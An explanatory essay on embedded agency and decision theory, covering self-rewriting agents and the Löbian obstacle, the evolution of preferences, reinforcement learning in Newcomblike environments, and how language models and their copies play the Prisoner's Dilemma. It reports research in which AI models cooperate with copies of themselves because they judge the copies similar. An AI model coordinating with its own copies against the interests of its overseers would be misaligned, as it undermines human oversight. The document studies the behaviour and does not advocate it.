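An agent that can rewrite itself has to choose its next program, much as its programmers chose its first. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that Orseau and Ring's definition also describes the goal of a machine deciding what its next version should be, in which case the designer is inside the world too.

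In the simplified framework, the agent makes one observation and takes one action. The action includes the internal state that the agent leaves behind, so rewriting itself is the same kind of act as moving a robot arm or leaving its code alone. The agent treats its future self as an ordinary part of the environment. It assigns some probability to the Cartesian boundary breaking down before its next choice, in which case its program will no longer determine what it does.

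The proposed agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that isn't fully trusted. The component can suggest a different action if it supplies a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is faulty. Programmers can see that this agent will do at least as well as the default, provided that its axioms prove only true statements.

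The agent runs into a problem when it considers a successor that works the same way and uses the same axioms. To repeat its programmers' argument, the agent would have to prove that everything its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove this about itself in general. The agent therefore can't use that argument to approve even an obviously safe change, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle. The programmers avoid it only because they believe the axioms without having derived that belief from them.

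Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can fail to achieve its goal if it simply assumes that its successors can be trusted. Their example is an agent that wants to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or prove that a later successor will, so it is fine to wait. Every successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. Without the added assumption, the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from proving that waiting is just as good, so an agent whose default is to press the button presses it.

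One partial solution is for an agent to start with a strong set of axioms and give each successor a slightly weaker set, which it can prove trustworthy. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify seven rewrites this way. A better partial solution uses an infinite series of systems, each of which trusts the next, but only about statements of a restricted form, such as that the machine doesn't destroy the world by a given time. This allows any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem, and they expect some version of the difficulty to affect agents that don't use formal proofs. They mention a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs and also puts off pressing the button forever.

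### Where the probabilities come from

Even a designer with unlimited computing power needs to know ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it. They suggest starting with a mixture of all computable environments and adjusting it to fit what people already know. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) likewise handles whatever is unknown with a universal prior, which favours simple explanations.

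Soares thinks a definition that requires the designer to supply ρ explains little about how an agent should learn about the world it is part of. Hibbard also finds the framework elegant, and general enough to cover any way of embedding an agent, but notes that it provides no way to calculate the probabilities.

Legg's list of environments can't be used unchanged because almost none of them contain the program being scored. Soares says it has been hard to define what it means for an environment to contain a program. A designer who is part of the world also has to use a shorter list. Soares imagines a reasoner that considers only worlds that run for at most t steps per turn. Going through all these worlds takes the reasoner more than t steps per turn, so its own world must run for more than t steps per turn too. The reasoner therefore gives zero probability to its own existence.

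Wyeth objects that the best program also depends on the machine. The best bits to write on one universal computer may not be the best on another, and the best pattern in the Game of Life probably looks completely different. Bounded optimality has the same problem, since the best program for one computer may not even run on another. Legg's measure also depends on a choice of computer, but only through the weights it gives to environments. When the task is prediction, evidence soon makes up for poorly chosen weights, whereas a program that doesn't run can't learn anything. The objection counts against space-time embedded intelligence as a general theory of intelligence, but it matters much less to an engineer who wants the best robot for one particular warehouse.

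Wyeth also says that the framework doesn't seem to have inspired any algorithms. *The World Is Bigger!* does derive one from a similar idea, an automaton that runs inside a universal computer. It proves that such an automaton is equivalent to an agent interacting with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent sees only part of the environment's current state. The paper therefore derives the boundary between agent and environment instead of assuming it. It scores agents by their ability to keep adapting as they learn new predictions, and presents a learning algorithm designed to achieve a high score. In its experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep adapting, while deep linear networks did better as their capacity increased. But this score replaces the designer's utility function, so the algorithm doesn't find the π* that Orseau and Ring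 defined.

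## Evolution as a designer of agents

A programmer who uses Orseau and Ring's formula has to supply the probability of everything the program might meet. Natural selection doesn't need these probabilities, because organisms live and breed in the actual world, and the kinds that leave more offspring on average become more common.

Suppose one type of plant flowers early and another flowers late. An early plant leaves four seedlings if its valley has no spring frost and none if it does. A late plant always leaves three. If frost strikes one valley in five each year, the early type averages 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 seedlings and gradually replaces the late type. Starting from half the population, it reaches about 78 percent after twenty generations.

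No plant could learn this from its own life. A plant leaves nothing in a frosty valley and four in a mild one, but it never finds out what it would have left as the other type. The figure of 3.2 describes the type as a whole rather than any single plant.

Many animals inherit preferences as well as fixed habits. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar at Simon Fraser University, argues that evolution made us care about food for its own sake, rather than giving us a utility function that counts only offspring, because two kinds of information have to be combined. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for us, but only the individual knows where the food is. An animal that inherits a liking for food, and then does the best it can with what it sees, uses both. A desire for descendants alone would also be hard to use as a guide, because most of the results come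 after the animal is dead.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two things that people call optimization. A *selection* process, such as a typical search algorithm, tries many options, scores each one and keeps the best. It can try any option at any time, its earlier trials don't change how good the later ones are, and only the option it finally returns matters.

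A *control* process acts once and can't go back. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path. Each turn affects where it can go next, and it gets full feedback only on the path it took. Saying that it steered well requires comparing that path with others it never flew, which brings back the difficulty of the two bills.

A controller can use selection to choose its actions. A chess program is a controller during a game because it can't take a move back, but it picks each move by searching through many moves in its model of the game. Selection can also produce controllers. Evolution, a selection process, has produced plants, which Demski compares to very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals without any apparent target represented inside them.

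Demski gives natural selection as an example of selection, but a commenter on the post objected that it lacks most of the features Demski lists. The commenter granted that organisms provide direct feedback on how good they are, but argued that evolution can only make small changes to what already exists and has no final product. How well a new type does also depends on earlier results, because earlier organisms make up much of its environment. Another commenter added that evolution has no map and works directly on the world. Demski had partly anticipated this. His best attempt at a definition was that selection is "offline", meaning only the end result counts, while control is "online", meaning every result counts as it happens. He then offered evolution as a counterexample, since it seemed to him obviously selection but much more online than offline. He suggests that selection and control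 may be two kinds of analysis instead of two kinds of thing.

The commenters are right that evolution is part of the world. If frost strikes every valley in the same spring, all the early plants die without offspring, whatever their average was before, and selection can't restore them. But evolution is outside each *organism*. Early and late plants grow at the same time, so both averages come from what actually happened, and nobody has to work out how an early plant would have done as a late one. The comparison also takes effect only in the next generation, after the plants being compared have acted.

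This advantage disappears at the level of the whole population. Selection compares types that coexist in one history, but it cannot compare that history with another in which the same population took a different course. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this matters.

### When like meets like

Two organisms meet, and each either cooperates or defects. Let the payoffs be numbers of offspring.

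| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator gets | 3 | 0 |
| Defector gets | 5 | 1 |

Each organism's type fixes what it does, and x is the share of cooperators. If pairs form at random, everyone meets a cooperator with probability x. Cooperators then average 3x and defectors average 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, which is higher at every x. Defectors therefore take over, and everyone ends up with 1. A designer who could fill one world with cooperators and another with defectors would find that the cooperators get 3 each. Selection depends instead on differences within the one population that exists, where defectors always do better than cooperators.

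Brian Skyrms dropped the assumption of random pairing in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). Organisms often meet their own type more than chance would predict, for example because relatives live close together. The relevant probability is then that of meeting a cooperator *given one's own type*. Skyrms pointed out that the right framework for this case is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of EDT. A person who reasons that way has to defend treating an act as evidence about somebody else, but in evolution the conditional probability is simply the proportion of cooperators that met other cooperators.

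Let σ, the *assortment*, be the extra chance of meeting one's own type. One way to picture it is that an organism meets its own type for certain with probability σ, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The chances of meeting a cooperator are then

for a cooperator: σ + (1 − σ)x

for a defector: (1 − σ)x

A cooperator gets 3 from each cooperator it meets and nothing from a defector. A defector gets 1 in any case and 4 more if it meets a cooperator. The average payoffs are

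cooperators: 3σ + 3(1 − σ)x

defectors: 1 + 4(1 − σ)x

Subtracting the second from the first gives the cooperators' lead:

3σ − 1 − (1 − σ)x

The lead shrinks as cooperators become more common, from 3σ − 1 when they are very rare to 4σ − 2 when nearly everyone cooperates. So cooperators do better at every frequency if σ is above 1/2, and at none if it is below 1/3. For values of σ in between, they do better only while their share of the population is below (3σ − 1)/(1 − σ). With σ = 0.4, that threshold is one third, where both types average 1.8 and the mix stays the same.

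Each of those cooperators would have had more offspring by defecting. It would have gained 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, since its act doesn't change whom it has met. The agent's table for Newcomb's problem has the same pattern. Selection follows something closer to the designer's table, because cooperators as a group have better partners. The resemblance is incomplete, though, because at σ = 0.4 which type does better depends on their frequencies, and those result from earlier selection. When a designer tests two robots in a warehouse, the first robot's success doesn't usually change the warehouse.

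### A preference that contains σ

In Skyrms's setting, each type comes with a fixed act. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let selection work on preferences instead. Each organism does what its preferences recommend, its acts determine its payoff, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. Any continuous utility function may compete, even one that has nothing to do with payoffs. Let π(x, y) be the payoff from doing x when one's partner does y. The utility function that turns out to be stable is

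u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first part is one's own payoff. The second is the payoff one would get if everyone acted as one does, which Alger and Weibull connect with Kant's rule to act only on principles one could will as universal law. They call the weight κ the "degree of morality" and an individual with such preferences a *homo moralis*. An individual with κ = 0 is the selfish agent of economics textbooks, and one with κ = 1 is a strict Kantian. Alger and Weibull prove that the stable κ equals σ.

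The idea of the proof is short. Suppose that nearly everyone does x and that a few mutants do z. The ordinary residents almost always meet each other and get π(x, x). A mutant meets another mutant with probability σ, so it averages

(1 − σ) × π(z, x) + σ × π(z, z)

This is the utility function above with κ = σ. Residents with that function already do what would give a mutant the highest payoff, so a mutant that does anything else gets a lower payoff.

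The simplest of a family of games in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) can represent a shared project. Two individuals contribute x and y, and the first gets 2(x + y) − x². A homo moralis contributes 1 + κ. Suppose that the partners are full siblings and that each child inherits its preferences from either parent with equal chance. A mutant who inherited a rare preference from one parent has a sibling with the same preference half the time, so σ = 1/2. (If children copied adults at random, σ would be zero.) The stable type has κ = 1/2 and contributes 1.5, and two of them get 3.75 each. Among them, a selfish mutant, who contributes 1, and a Kantian mutant, who contributes 2, both average 3.5. In a selfish population everyone gets 3, and a mutant who contributes 1.5 averages 3.25 and spreads.

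The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The population is very large, and pairs of individuals play a game in which both have the same options and payoffs. The options must be continuous, like the size of a contribution or the probability of cooperating.
- σ is fixed from outside, and nothing the organisms do changes it.
- Nobody can see a partner's preferences. Each type nevertheless does what is best by its own preferences, given how common the types are and what they do.
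- Only one mutant type appears at a time, and it is rare.
- The stable type has a single best reply to its own behaviour. It is safe only from types that would act differently, since a mutant that acts the same gets the same payoff.

To show the other half of the result, that types which act differently can't last, Alger and Weibull also assume that for every possible act, some possible mutant is committed to it.

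Requiring continuous options changes the thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an organism can cooperate some of the time, the stable probability of cooperating is (4σ − 1)/(1 + σ), which rises from zero at σ = 1/4 to one at σ = 2/3. With σ = 0.3, a rare mutant that always cooperates among defectors averages 0.9 and dies out, but one that cooperates a third of the time averages about 1.03 and spreads. The first cooperator in a pair raises their joint payoff from 2 to 5, and the second only from 5 to 6, so a little cooperation between relatives yields a more than proportional share of the gain from full cooperation.

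In the theorem, an organism's preferences come to reflect a fact about its situation, σ. A sibling who contributes 1.5 doesn't need to know σ. Its preferences lead it to contribute that amount as long as it expects its partner to act like everyone else. A person in that position might say that contributing was the right thing to do. A selfish evidential agent that knew σ, and took its own choice as evidence of its partner's, would also contribute 1.5, because σ would enter its calculation as a probability.

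An agent that had σ in both places would count it twice. It would contribute 1.75, and a population of such agents would get about 3.94 each, more than before. But a rare mutant who contributed 1.5 would average 4.00 and spread. So the best decision rule to give an organism depends on the preferences it already has.

Akdeniz and colleagues stress, however, that the model's definition of equilibrium assumes individuals know a lot. Residents and mutants are both assumed to know, among other things, their own type's chances of meeting each type and what the other type prefers. While mutants are rare, residents can do without most of this knowledge, because nearly everyone they meet is like them. Mutants need σ to work out whom they will meet, unless they are a type that always acts the same way.

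Akdeniz and colleagues also found a counterexample to the theorem as published. In another game from the same family, with σ = 1/2, residents contribute 1.5 and earn a payoff of 3.75. A mutant that is indifferent between contributing 1.45 and 1.55, and picks between them at random, earns 3.75124 on average. This mutant isn't a copy of the resident and can invade. They consider this a minor failure that can be repaired by restricting which mutants are allowed.

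A more serious criticism is that evolution may not favour morality over ordinary altruism. An ordinary altruist gives some weight α to the partner's actual payoff, without asking what would happen if everyone did the same. With α = σ, the altruist contributes 1.5 to the siblings' project, as the moral type does. Alger and Weibull had stressed that altruism and morality can lead to very different behaviour, which suggests that morality wins where they differ. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, argue that it doesn't. In some games the moral type has no equilibrium, so there are no payoffs to compare, and it counts as stable only because of how the definition is worded. Alger and Weibull (2012), in a working-paper version, call this stability by "walk over". Letting players randomise can close this gap, and there are two ways to do it. In one,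 altruists invade the moral type as soon as the two act differently. In the other, every equilibrium among moral types is also an equilibrium among altruists. We therefore learn more from the mathematics about how relatives will behave than about why. Selection responds to σ, but the organism's motive may be either a sense of duty or concern for a brother.

### Preferences that others can see

In Alger and Weibull's model, organisms can't see each other's preferences. If they could, a preference would also affect an organism's payoff by changing how others treat it. Suppose one person proposes how to split $10 and another accepts or refuses, and both get nothing if the offer is refused. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1. A responder who is known to hate unfair offers, and to refuse anything under $4, will be offered $4 and so never has to lose money by refusing. If nobody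 can see the responder's preferences, a rare responder who hates unfair offers is offered the same $1 as everyone else, refuses it and gets nothing.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) compares visible and invisible preferences when partners meet at random (σ = 0). When preferences are invisible, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium in payoffs. All strict equilibria, where anyone who changed only their own act would get less, are stable. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must instead be *efficient*, which roughly means that no other way of playing would give everyone a higher average payoff.

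The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium and gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Take a population of defectors and add a few mutants that cooperate when they recognise their own kind and defect otherwise. They get 1 against defectors, as the defectors do, but 3 against each other, so they spread. If they can't recognise each other, they have to treat all partners alike, and nearly all their cooperation goes to defectors, who don't return it.

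This works even if recognition is rare. As long as the mutants never mistake a non-mutant for one of their own, they lose nothing when they fail to recognise each other. If only one of a pair recognises the other, they get 0 and 5, which still averages 2.5. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that inefficient strict equilibria may become unstable with any observability, however small. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on the signal being fully revealing when it arrives. If the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable however often players receive it. A mutant that acted on such a signal would mostly cooperate with defectors.

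When a partner can see an organism's preferences, the partner resembles Newcomb's predictor. Selection favours whichever type does better on average with either one, so it can produce a disposition to refuse bad offers even though refusing never benefits the organism at the time. It would do this without the organism representing the predictor.

But the organism has to act on the preferences that others see. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises models of this kind for assuming that agents always play an equilibrium of the game defined by their own preferences. Dropping that assumption can undermine the finding that evolution favours concern for others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a mutant that looked exactly like a conditional cooperator but defected would get a payoff of 5 from each real one. The advantage of visible preferences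 lasts only if such fakes are rare or easy to detect.

Most human encounters fall between the two cases. Akdeniz and colleagues note that people are typically better than other animals at working out what others want, which makes private preferences an odd starting point for a theory of *human* morality.

### When the environment changes first

Selection favours whatever did well in the past and takes time to respond when conditions change. In the earlier example, the early-flowering plants grew from half the population to about 96 percent over fifty generations in which frost struck one valley in five. If frost then strikes two valleys in five, the early type averages only 2.4 seedlings against the late type's 3, but it remains in the majority for another fourteen generations.

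If the frost rate instead switches back and forth every generation, selection can't keep up. The early type gains about 7 percent on the late type in a mild generation and loses 20 percent in a harsh one, so the late type wins, even though it does worse half the time. A plant that could sense frost coming, and flower late only then, would average 3.8 seedlings in mild generations and 3.6 in harsh ones, and would replace both types. So facts that hold for many generations can go into an organism's inherited makeup, but it needs senses to deal with facts that change quickly, provided there is something to sense.

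A preference can go out of date in the same way. Suppose the siblings with κ = 1/2 scatter, so that their descendants share projects only with strangers and σ falls to zero. The descendants still contribute 1.5, and each now has a quarter of an offspring fewer than if it contributed 1. A selfish type that starts as one individual in a thousand takes about a hundred generations to reach half the population, or about 2,500 years if a generation is 25 years. Meanwhile, the others have no false belief to correct, since they may know that their partners are strangers and still want to do what would be best if everyone did it. If they had instead inherited a rule that made kindness depend on signs of kinship, they would have adjusted at once.

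Human morality extends to strangers. Akdeniz and colleagues count this as evidence against explaining morality by assortment and private preferences, along with the fact that relatedness within human populations isn't unusual. They also point out that people are good at recognising kin and that culture may produce assortment in ways other species lack. A defender of the theory could answer that our preferences date from a time when most partners were relatives. That may be true, but it needs independent evidence about how people used to live. Without such evidence, the theory could explain kindness to strangers and indifference to them equally well.

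## Training as a designer of agents

Descendants who keep helping strangers have inherited a preference that suited an earlier environment. A machine that learns by trial and error also keeps the behavior that scored well in the past, but engineers choose both the environment it learns in and the score. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program runs a policy, scores the results with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The program may repeat this millions of times.

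The engineers also build the boundary between agent and environment by deciding which signals count as observations and which outputs count as actions, and they write the code that calculates the reward. Training therefore seems to be in the designer's position, since it could run two policies and keep the better one. Most algorithms use less computation by running only the current policy, recording how each action turned out, and shifting the policy towards the actions that did best. They compare actions rather than policies, and the two comparisons are sure to agree only if the environment reacts to what the agent does and not to how it chooses.

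### When other drivers know the car

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents and somewhat longer trips, which is presumably worth it. But once many such cars are on the road and always drive carefully, people learn that the cars will give way and start cutting them off. Trips become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, but not the effect of other drivers knowing that the car is always careful.

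Bell and colleagues call this kind of environment a *Newcomblike decision process*. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they also depend on the agent's policy, which may choose actions at random. The model doesn't require other people in the environment to respond rationally to the policy, so it covers drivers with only a rough idea of how the car behaves.

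The learners they study are *value-based*. For each state and action, such a learner estimates the reward that will follow. An "epsilon-greedy" learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random. A "softmax" learner gives every action some probability, and actions with higher estimates get more. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the best action. Both kinds of learner normally experiment less as training goes on.

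Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that each action it takes is the best one available given that the agent has that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually chooses the actions it estimates to be best and that its estimates become accurate. If some other action did better under the final policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would change its policy. Philosophers had already proposed ratifiability as a condition on rational decisions, but the theorem describes what a common kind of algorithm does, whether or not that is rational.

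### A learner in front of two boxes

In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. Let p be the probability that the policy takes only the opaque box. The predictor knows p but can't foresee how the agent's random choice will come out, so the box is full with probability p. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

average for the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

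| p | Taking one box | Taking both | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that starts at p = 0.9 finds that taking both boxes yields 5 more, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, which lowers both estimates, but taking both still yields 5 more. The only ratifiable policy is to take both every time, which averages 5, whereas always taking one box would have averaged 10. The learner can reach the worse policy even if its estimates are accurate throughout, because it compares two columns within one row, while a designer would compare the entries in the last column.

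A learner that stops experimenting early may avoid this result. If it settles on taking one box every time, it never learns that taking both would yield more, and it can keep collecting 10.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always favour two-boxing. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the *act* with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary decision process. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, taking one box earns far more on average, so an ordinary learner takes one box. Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried unmodified learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and these settled on the acts with the highest expected utility. The same algorithm can therefore look evidential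 or causal, depending on what the predictor forecasts. If the forecast tracks each act, the average reward after an act reflects the correlation between act and forecast. That correlation disappears from the data if the forecast tracks only the policy, because the box is then equally likely to be full whichever act the agent takes.

### Learners that never settle

Every Newcomblike process has a ratifiable policy if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a case from Gibbard and Harper, an agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has predicted the agent's policy and waits in one of the cities. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pick a city by tossing a fair coin, for an average payoff of 5.

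An epsilon-greedy learner can't choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability, because it always picks its current favourite except on rare random trials. While it favours Damascus, Death is nearly always there, so the trials in Aleppo go well. The learner then switches to Aleppo, and Death does too. It keeps switching between the cities and earns close to 0.

Softmax learners can mix their actions, and they often do better. Bell and colleagues changed the rewards so that dying in Aleppo was worth 5, which makes going there two thirds of the time the best policy. In their simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, and a learner near that mix tends to move away from it. They proved that a softmax learner in this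 problem almost surely never settles on a policy.

They suspect the same of a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picks each move with the same probability as the learner. A win scores 1 and a loss scores -10. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, which is the best possible average score. But paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, so the learner doesn't stay with rock. In five simulated runs, an epsilon-greedy learner kept switching between moves, staying on each for longer and longer.

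A learner that converges may still not converge to the best ratifiable policy. Suppose two copies of a policy each choose a or b, and each gets a reward of 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable, although always choosing a would give each copy twice the reward.

Value-based learning still finds the best policy in some such environments, including ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues also expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike.

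### Scoring whole policies

A learner can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by assigning values to policies instead of actions. It takes one box for long enough to see an average payoff of 10, takes both for long enough to see an average payoff of 5, and then goes back to taking one. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners end up with the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider.

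A designer compares whole policies, which can take many trials. With ten states and two actions in each, a value-based learner needs only 20 estimates, but there are 1,024 deterministic policies. Newer methods are meant to predict a policy's value from its description, so the learner doesn't have to run every policy. Bell and colleagues think this avoids the problem in principle, but are unsure how practical it would be. Each trial also has to last long enough for the environment to respond to the policy. Other drivers might take months to learn how a new car behaves, so a fair test might need one city full of careful cars and another full of aggressive ones.

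Adjusting a policy directly isn't enough to escape the trap. "Policy-gradient" methods change the policy's probabilities in whatever direction seems to raise the average reward. In the example above, the average is 5 + 5p, so it rises by 5 for each unit of p. But the standard method estimates this slope by comparing the rewards of the actions it has tried, which gives

10p − (10p + 5) = −5

The estimate leaves out the predictor's response to a change in p, which is worth 10, so it has the wrong sign. (Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods for later work.)

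### How the overseer calculates the reward

In many applications the reward isn't a sum of money that the environment hands over. Somebody has to judge how well the agent did. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that acts to get the highest score from an overseer, which may be a person or a piece of code. The overseer scores each act by its expected utility, and there are two ways to calculate that. With U for the utility, a for the act and o for what the overseer observes, they are

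evidential: E[U | a, o]

causal: E[U | do(a), o]

The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that something sets the act from outside, so that the act is no longer evidence about its usual causes. The agent also has its own decision theory for working out which act will score best. The system therefore contains two decision theories, and they may rank acts differently.

Oesterheld finds that the outcome depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 percent of the time. If the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent got, the score depends only on the money. A causal agent then takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, however the overseer does the calculation.

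Now suppose the money goes into something useful that the overseer can't observe, so the overseer can only score the act. An evidential overseer scores taking one box higher, and a causal overseer scores taking both higher. Evidential and causal agents both then do whatever the overseer's decision theory recommends, because the act directly causes the score.

This forces a causal overseer either to give scores that seem inaccurate or to accept an agent that seems to choose badly. After the agent has taken one box, even a causal theorist agrees that it has probably got the million, so the evidential formula gives the most accurate estimate of how well things went. But the agent will also use scores based on that formula to decide what to do, so it will take one box.

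Oesterheld concludes that engineers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail should have the overseer assign rewards before observing the results. These rewards are less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer looks at both the act and the results, the engineers need to align the decision theories of both the overseer and the agent. The argument covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, so it doesn't explain how an agent would acquire either decision theory during training.

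### How language models choose

Language models learn by predicting text and then get further training as assistants. Nobody designed them for Newcomb-like problems, but they may face such problems often because many agents run on the same few models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. They told the models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent.

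When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models defected at 0 percent, cooperated at 100 percent, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of samples at a score of 80 percent, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

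Kundu and colleagues also used another model to classify the players' written reasoning. In every setting, the players gave important weight to maximizing their own payoff and rarely considered the total payoff. As the score rose, they relied more on the idea that similar agents will choose alike. This reasoning resembles that of a selfish evidential agent more than a kind one. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision maker, as a causal agent would.

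But the models may not have been weighing evidence. Three of them cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In further tests, the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. Merely mentioning similarity may be part of what makes these models cooperate.

Kundu and colleagues define a *similarity equilibrium* to describe the more regular behaviour. A strategy is stable if an agent would not gain by switching to another, assuming that the other player would make the same switch with probability b. With two players, this is the same condition that Alger and Weibull derived for relatives, with b in place of σ. So a model that reasons this way from a reported score chooses the same action that selection would produce in relatives, without any history of selection among its copies.

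### Knowing the theories and preferring one

DTBench is the largest set of questions on these problems. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 537 multiple-choice questions in it. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model can reason about Newcomb-like situations. Guessing would get 40 percent of them right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the 407 correctly, so those questions can hardly separate the best models any more.

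Oesterheld and colleagues introduced the questions in 2024. They found that models which did better on the questions with correct answers also agreed more with EDT on the attitude questions. As Kundu and colleagues note, Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

The label "EDT" is misleading here, though. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for that model, people who worked on the questions said that EDT and FDT nearly always give the same answers to them. Of the 17 questions they went through on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, only two separated ordinary EDT from the updateless theories. The review adds that Opus 4.7 answers no when asked outright whether it endorses EDT. It is safer to say that more capable models reject CDT more often.

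The correlation doesn't show that better reasoning leads models away from CDT, because newer models also have different training. In an informal poll, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, all the major models took one box. The pollster suggests that they may have learned to do this from text by people who write about decision theory online, for instance on the forum LessWrong. That would explain why models agree on a question that still divides philosophers, though the poll was small.

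### Training a model against its copies

Training can also push a model the other way, toward causal decision theory. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. If both players cooperated, each got 1, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 and the defector gained 2.

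If both copies cooperate with probability p, each can expect p points, so a designer comparing whole policies would choose one that always cooperates. The training did something else. It took 16 answers to the same problem and gave each a grade equal to its average result against the other 15. It then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose that eight answers cooperate. The grades are

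cooperators: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 ≈ −0.07

defectors: (8 × 2) / 15 ≈ 1.07

The average is 0.5, so training favours defection. The gap between the two grades is the same for any mix of answers, so training keeps favouring defection until everyone defects and gets 0. As in the two-box example, the method compares acts while holding the policy fixed. The group also works like a population with randomly paired partners, where selection favours defectors too.

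The training changed Kimi's answers to general questions about decision theory. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory when asked directly. On the attitude questions from DTBench, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while two changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

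This could mean that Kimi learned to reason causally or, more simply, that it learned to defect and so came to favour CDT. A commenter pointed out that people generally associate CDT with defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers stress that they chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to find. In more realistic training with many agents, the pressure may be much weaker, and later training might easily reverse it.

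Based on Oesterheld's argument, an overseer could also grade the same answers by scoring each act alone and assuming that the copy would do the same. Cooperating would then score 1 and defecting 0, so training on those grades would favour cooperation. Engineers could therefore end up choosing between decision theories when they only meant to choose a convenient scoring rule.

### The boundary inside a language-model agent

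To turn a language model into an agent, engineers surround it with software that acts on its output. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes the usual loop. The software gives the model a text containing the user's goal, the available tools and the results so far. The model writes an action, such as a search or a piece of code. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and repeats the process until a stopping condition is met. The software also controls the agent's permissions, memory and error handling.

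This boundary lets engineers build a useful agent quickly. Models learn from text that already records how people plan, follow procedures and correct mistakes, so the agent doesn't have to discover all this by acting. The agent can leave calculations to tools that do them reliably. Because every action passes through the boundary in a readable form, engineers can log it, block it or run it in isolation without retraining the model.

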